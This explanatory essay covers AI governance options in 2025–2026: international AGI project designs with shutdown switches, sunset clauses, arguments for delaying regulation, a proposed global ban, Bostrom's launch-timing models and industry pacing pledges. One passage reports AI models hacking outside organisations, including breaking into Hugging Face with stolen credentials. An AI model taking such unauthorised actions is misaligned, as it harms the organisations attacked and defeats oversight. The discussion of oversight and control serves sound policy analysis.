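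Physical checks might matter more than votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and decrypting the model would require two-thirds of them to agree. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), which adds footnotes to the same text, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the switches and suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips instead.

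In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues for involving several countries because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but a whole coalition is unlikely to. Several governments writing an AI's constitution together would also be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state. This argument is strongest if the partners can act without the largest member. Under the draft, if the United States became authoritarian, the other founders could stop the project only by using the physical checks or by assembling more than a third of the votes, starting from 15%.

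The project is also supposed to gain time, because a monopoly on AGI would let it pause without a rival overtaking it. To get that far ahead, MacAskill wants governments to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly make that trade for the ability to stop and start. People who doubt that a government would stop at the crucial time will see it as a bad trade, because AGI would come sooner whether or not the government later chose to pause.

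The treaty is explicitly temporary. Members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. This deadline offers limited protection, because an intelligence explosion could be over within five years, and the interim members would by then have made most of the decisions that mattered. The draft also doesn't say what happens if members miss the deadline. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block new terms, and it would have the most to gain from keeping the old ones. MacAskill lists what such a project should achieve, roughly from most to least important, and puts avoiding lock-in last.

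He has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that better software alone will bring fairly modest progress, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to build AI that does what people intend. If so, there is less need for a monopoly, but one would still be dangerous.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, aims to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, which MacAskill's international project is meant to build. Its drafters say they aren't policymakers or experts in international law, and they expect governments to divide its provisions among several treaties. Both drafts arguably keep options open, the ban by leaving people free to build superintelligence later and the project by leaving them freer to decide how to use it. The ban is better if people are likely to lose control of what they build,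 and the project is better if a ban would mainly restrain the countries willing to obey it.

### Laws with an expiry date

In law, a temporary commitment usually takes the form of a reauthorisation or "sunset" clause, which MacAskill recommends for any major new law or institution. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the Earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that after about 19 years, most of the adults alive when a law was passed would be dead.

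Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though later generations can repeal them, because repeal is difficult when factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to get past various checks. If a law has an expiry date, its opponents don't need a majority to end it, because it lapses unless its supporters win a majority to renew it.

Madison replied that the country might be left without a government between one constitution and the next. He also thought property would lose value as the expiry date approached, since owners couldn't be sure that the next law would protect it. He expected violent struggles over what would replace the old rules. An asteroid miner with a 20-year licence would face the same uncertainty in year 19 and have a strong reason to spend money on lobbying.

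Modern sunset clauses have worked in different ways. British income tax, which Parliament brought back in 1842 as a temporary measure, still expires every year, and Parliament has renewed it every time. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Congress also put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

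These examples show that a sunset clause can lead to routine renewal, a real lapse or a permanent law. They can't show how common each result is, because people remember them partly for being unusual or controversial. They suggest that the expiry date matters less than who wants the law when that date arrives. A tax that funds the government is unlikely to lapse by accident. A temporary world government would have the same advantage, since the people voting on its renewal might depend on it for their income and safety.

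National sunset clauses also rely on other institutions to enforce them. When a surveillance power lapses, judges stop approving its use, and officials usually obey the judges. If a world government's mandate expired, there might be nobody above it to make it step down, particularly if AI systems ran its police and army. Those systems would have to be built to stop obeying the government on the expiry date, and someone outside the government would have to be able to check that they had been.

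MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a certain amount of computation, because years may be a poor measure of time once AI thinks much faster than people. But anyone who wanted the law to end sooner could run more computers. Suppose a law lasted for as much computation as the world would do in 20 years at its current rate. If the rate tripled every year, the law would expire in a little over three years. Early expiry might suit a law about AI rights drafted in ignorance, but it would be a bad way to limit a moratorium on AI development.

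### The price of a temporary rule

The earlier numerical example helps show when a temporary commitment is worth having. With a 30% chance of closure by others, committing now was worth 28 and waiting only 8. Suppose states can adopt a temporary rule that reduces this chance to 5%, and that negotiating and enforcing it subtracts 10 from the value of waiting. Waiting is then worth 50 − 140 × 0.05 − 10 = 33, so the rule is better than either alternative, although it can last too long or end too soon.

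| What happens | Worth |
|---|---|
| The owner waits without a rule | 8 |
| The owner commits now | 28 |
| The temporary rule works as planned | 33 |
| The rule lapses before anyone learns the truth | −2 |
| Nobody can ever repeal the rule | 0 |

If nobody can repeal the rule, the project never goes ahead, even if it turns out to be good, and this outcome is worth 0 in the example. If *s* is the chance that the rule can't be repealed, the rule is worth 33 × (1 − *s*), which falls below 28 once *s* exceeds about 15%. If a permanent rule were harmful, for example because its enforcers became tyrants, and was worth −50, the limit would be about 6%.

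If the rule lapses too soon, the chance of closure by others returns to 30%, but states have still borne the rule's burden. The rule is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, and a 14% chance of such a lapse is enough to remove its advantage over committing. So drafters can't make a rule safe just by giving it a short term, because that replaces one risk with another of about the same size. Frequent renewals can also add risk. If each renewal carried a 3% chance that the people in charge would make the rule permanent, the total chance would be about 14% after five renewals and 17% after six.

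These limits are strict because committing now is a fairly good option in the example. In practice, hardly anyone proposes committing now to a permanent constitution for the galaxy. If the realistic alternative is to wait with no rule, which is worth 8, a temporary rule is better as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 76%. A government considering MacAskill's clause on travel beyond the solar system is probably closer to this situation, but one considering a treaty to build AGI may not be, because well-regulated companies could be a reasonable alternative.

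The calculation also assumes that the truth will come out while the rule is in force. If there is only an even chance of that, the rule is worth about 18, 10 less than committing. The rule is better than committing only if that chance is above about 84%. A moratorium that funds no research and schedules no negotiations would have difficulty reaching that threshold.

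## Waiting to regulate or slow AI, and what waiting costs, 2025 and 2026

Some people oppose new AI laws, some want governments to prepare for them, and some want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. All of them say they are keeping options open. They disagree about which steps would be hard to undo and what will happen while governments wait.

### The case for not passing AI bills yet

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2025) applies real options theory to AI bills. He thinks the "pacing problem" that people often worry about, a widening gap as technology changes faster than the law, is often a reason to wait. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. In his view, lawmakers should weigh the flexibility they lose by acting now against the new rule's benefits.

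Rinehart adds that waiting wouldn't leave AI unregulated, because the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Companies often ask for new laws because they want certainty, but he warns that badly written state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does.

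The argument for waiting to regulate AI is the same as the argument for postponing building a factory, and it depends on the same conditions. The first is that laws are hard to undo, which is fairly plausible, since agencies and companies organise themselves around a rule once it exists. But publishing the files needed to run an AI model is permanent too. As in climate policy, regulating and waiting can each lead to an irreversible step, and somebody has to judge which one matters more.

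Regulators must also learn something while they wait, and still be able to act on it. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection is more important than prevention. That is hard to accept for a disaster that nobody could stop once it began. Even where detection would help, inspectors need access to the systems, and companies must be required to report what they find. Both may require new laws.

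### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI also want to leave most substantive rules for later, but they want governments to spend the time preparing. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. This means AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
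2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption is the main difference from Rinehart. An investor who postpones building a factory can usually still hire builders next year. But a government can't regulate AI well at short notice, whatever its legal powers, if it has no AI experts, no secure way to receive companies' secrets and no experience of testing models. To keep the option of regulating later, it has to develop these capacities beforehand.

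The proposal is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would pay. They think governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on capacity, even if there is a 95% chance that a given measure achieves nothing, because the other 5% could affect the most important invention in history. The limit they set is on costs to innovation, which they want to keep negligible. They recommend several measures:

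- **Reporting.** Companies would give sensitive information to a government office and publish the rest. An abandoned rule from the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors could later check whether companies follow their own safety plans.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees could tell a federal agency about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects only some employees who warn of catastrophic risks.
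- **Evaluations.** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, a legal basis and more money. Governments would also subsidise independent testers.
- **Security.** The government would write standards to protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A country can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has already stolen.
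- **Hiring.** Agencies would recruit more experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.
- **Flexible definitions.** Agencies would decide which models a law covers and update the definition as the technology changes.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, shows why definitions matter. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold lawmakers probably added to reassure startups that the law would never reach them. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill would not have covered that model, and changing the threshold would have required another bill. An agency could have changed it faster, but could also have raised it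 to please the companies.

Winter and Bullock use the same reasoning to argue against stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium whose original version would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the moratorium would have been hard to reverse, and Congress might have taken years to pass a federal law to replace the state ones. Winter and Bullock would let Congress override state laws once it has decided on a federal approach, even if that approach is to have no rules.

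Rinehart sees state laws as premature commitments, while Winter and Bullock see them as a second-best option that Congress would be foolish to remove before it has something better. Winter and Bullock's view seems stronger as an argument about keeping options open, because Congress can still override a state law later. It is weaker if companies redesign their products nationwide to comply with the strictest state's law, since a later federal law wouldn't necessarily reverse those changes.

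But the difficulty of passing federal laws also weakens Winter and Bullock's own plan. If Congress passes so few laws that it probably couldn't undo a moratorium, it may also be unable to pass substantive AI rules quickly. In that case, an agency's experts would know what to do but lack the authority to do it. Winter and Bullock do suggest giving agencies flexible authority in advance, but they answer fears of overregulation by stressing that the plan's measures aren't "weighty substantive authorities". Limiting the plan's powers reassures people worried about government power, but it also limits what a government could do in an emergency.

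### Who could abuse the option, and when to use it

Critics might say that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or against its opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In that dispute, officials appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

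This answer works for most items on the list. A would-be autocrat would probably not benefit much from whistleblower protection. Reporting is more ambiguous, because an office that knows which unreleased models are most capable also knows which ones the army might want. Supervision by elected politicians helps least when those politicians are abusing their power.

Flexibility can also reduce public control. Agencies can update rules quickly if they don't have to consult the public first, but people then lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock say governments must strike a balance, and argue that an unprepared government is more likely to end up running a secret crash programme. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how much consultation to give up. Their strongest point is that they mostly ask for information, which voters also need to make choices.

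The plan is vaguest about when to stop waiting. Dixit and Pindyck could calculate the price at which a firm should build its factory. Winter and Bullock say that governments should act if it becomes clear that they need to address an intolerable risk, and admit that people may disagree about when that is. They mention "if-then" rules that take effect after a specific event, but don't say which events should trigger them.

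In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the startup Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that its models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether these incidents were the signal to regulate or a reason to collect more reports. Without an agreed trigger, a government can go on preparing indefinitely. As with the Moon Agreement, it would help to decide in advance who declares that the time has come, and what happens if nobody does.

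In a July letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies called for the same kind of preparation. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for "the option to buy time", not for a slowdown now. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* similarly recommends steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

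### A binding halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think preparing to slow down is far too little. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms.

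If they are right about the danger, only a halt keeps many options open, because governments could later lift a ban but could not reverse extinction. Like Rinehart, they want to avoid committing too early, though to a technology rather than a law. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they appear to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

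Winter and Bullock give several reasons against a ban. They expect authoritarian states to continue the research if democracies stop. They doubt that the possible harm from AI is any more "infinite" than the possible benefit, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also prefer to presume that a new technology will be good overall, because most have been. That record is weak evidence about extinction, because if an earlier technology had caused it, nobody would be here to look at the record.

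Their political argument for reporting rules and whistleblower protection is better. These measures have a realistic chance of becoming law soon, unlike a worldwide ban, and supporters of a ban can back them while campaigning for more. Governments enforcing a ban would also need inspectors, secure channels for information and people who understand the technology. But if the danger is only a few years away, politicians may treat the easy measures as enough.

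A ban on research is especially hard to keep temporary. Computer chips might keep improving during the halt, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. If governments also stopped chip development, they would need to control much more of the economy. And a treaty with no end date might never be lifted, as Hanson feared of the long reflection.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes something between a permanent ban and a voluntary slowdown by industry. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China is determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far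 longer than the American lead over China, so one country can't gain enough time by slowing down alone.

Unlike a simple ban, this plan specifies what happens if the negotiations fail, but it is still very demanding. The group's own scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the two countries pause the most advanced research for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the idea of leaders setting aside politics and greed to do this as a bit like a fairy tale. It also argues that the pause would be less costly than it sounds, because existing AI could support years of economic growth while governments and companies built the infrastructure to use it.

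### Who pays for delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, some of the people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived far longer. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only people alive today counted. In his earlier argument for accepting very long delays, he also counted everyone who might live in the future.

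The simplest version compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes everyone's risk of dying will stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Write *x* for the probability of that disaster. Launching increases life expectancy if

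(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Even with a 95% chance that everyone dies, the average is 70 years. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and a patient can often postpone surgery until the surgeons are better. In the next version, safety research makes disaster less likely over time while people go on dying from other causes. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die each year. So it is worth waiting as long as

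yearly fall in *x* > (1 − *x*)/40 − 1/1,400

If the risk is now 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. If the risk is 50%, a 1.2-point drop is enough, because the people who die during the wait had a smaller chance of benefiting anyway. The table shows the best waiting times if research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

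| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch now | Launch now | 20 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress can make it pointless. The second entry in the top row is alarming because it implies that, if the risk is 50% and research barely reduces it, people maximising their life expectancy should go ahead today despite an even chance that everyone dies.

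The answer changes if people value a year of life less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best wait from 8 months to more than two and a half years, if the starting risk is 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk is removed each year. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the acceptable risk goes back up to about 72%. Bostrom finds that when the difference in quality is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, since people want the better life to start.

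Most people are also averse to risk. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, using an estimate from health economics. Someone with those preferences would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. Without discounting, risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk in the simple model only to about 93%. Combined with discounting, it lengthens the waits somewhat.

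A more realistic version divides the wait into two periods. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the plan further, because people can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

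This resembles the trade MacAskill would make in his international project. Both depend on developers pausing later, when competition would be strongest and the system most valuable.

A delay harms some people more than others. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a disaster and may not live to see a safer launch of superintelligence, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour launching earlier. But if people expected ordinary medicine to produce anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence, most of them could reasonably wait decades for safer AI.

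The main objection is that the paper leaves out too much to guide policy. A patient who chooses surgery risks one life, with consent. A failed launch would kill children and people who had refused the gamble, and there would be no later generations. The omission changes the answer enormously. One percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, roughly as many as die of all causes in 16 months. If one also counts the 10<sup>14</sup> future lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for an Earthbound humanity, the same percentage point means a trillion lives, as many as would be lost to ordinary deaths in about 16,000 years. (Cutting a life short and preventing one from starting may not be equally bad, but the gap is very large.)

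The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism, and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. That is partly unfair, since Bostrom says the models don't by themselves support particular policies. In the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse existential risk but left it out because of the length. Still, readers are likely to remember "97%" better than the qualifications. The paper shows that people who want a long pause should say how they would weigh the deaths during it. A longtermist has an answer, but someone who cares only about people alive today will find it harder to defend a pause of many decades unless the initial risk is very high.

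Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may be less willing to pause when it matters. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where fewer people can scrutinise it. A brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. These dangers are real, though most depend on how governments design the pause, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are.

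### What companies had agreed to by December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow its progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

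The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during that time, so most of the work that leads to better models doesn't stop. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low, but the postponement would have to be many times longer to give governments a useful amount of time.

The delay could still be worthwhile because of what Anthropic does during it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, will move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. If this work prevents a rival from stealing the next model, it preserves an option that nobody could recover after a theft. Measuring only how many days progress slows would leave out this benefit.

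Outsiders can't easily check any of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. The article still infers that the schedule did change, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A rival with the same doubts has little reason to slow down in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

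Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every leading company. This would slow the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately, and the results are similar. ("White-collar work" here means nearly all of it.)

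| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A waiting period slows AI more than the single delay because it applies to every new model. But while they wait, companies can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. All these figures come from one model of a process nobody has seen, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

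### Limits on capability and bills in Congress

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it said common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

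This would keep open the question of how intelligent AI should be allowed to become, with no fixed end date. Unlike a six-week delay, the wait would end when people had learned something they need to know. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much more capable.

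Amodei proposes a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine leading models, and the government could block a model's training or release. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further. He agrees with Winter and Bullock on preserving state laws, but blocking a model goes well beyond the information-gathering they recommend for now.

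Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is closest to radical optionality because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company could not release its model if the regulator did nothing, whereas today it can release one unless the government acts.

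The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This would keep open the option of slowing the whole American industry, which no company can do alone. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, about 13 times as long as Anthropic's delay, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028. Until then, the pace of AI development would depend largely on voluntary steps like Anthropic's, which the company describes as experiments and can end at any time.
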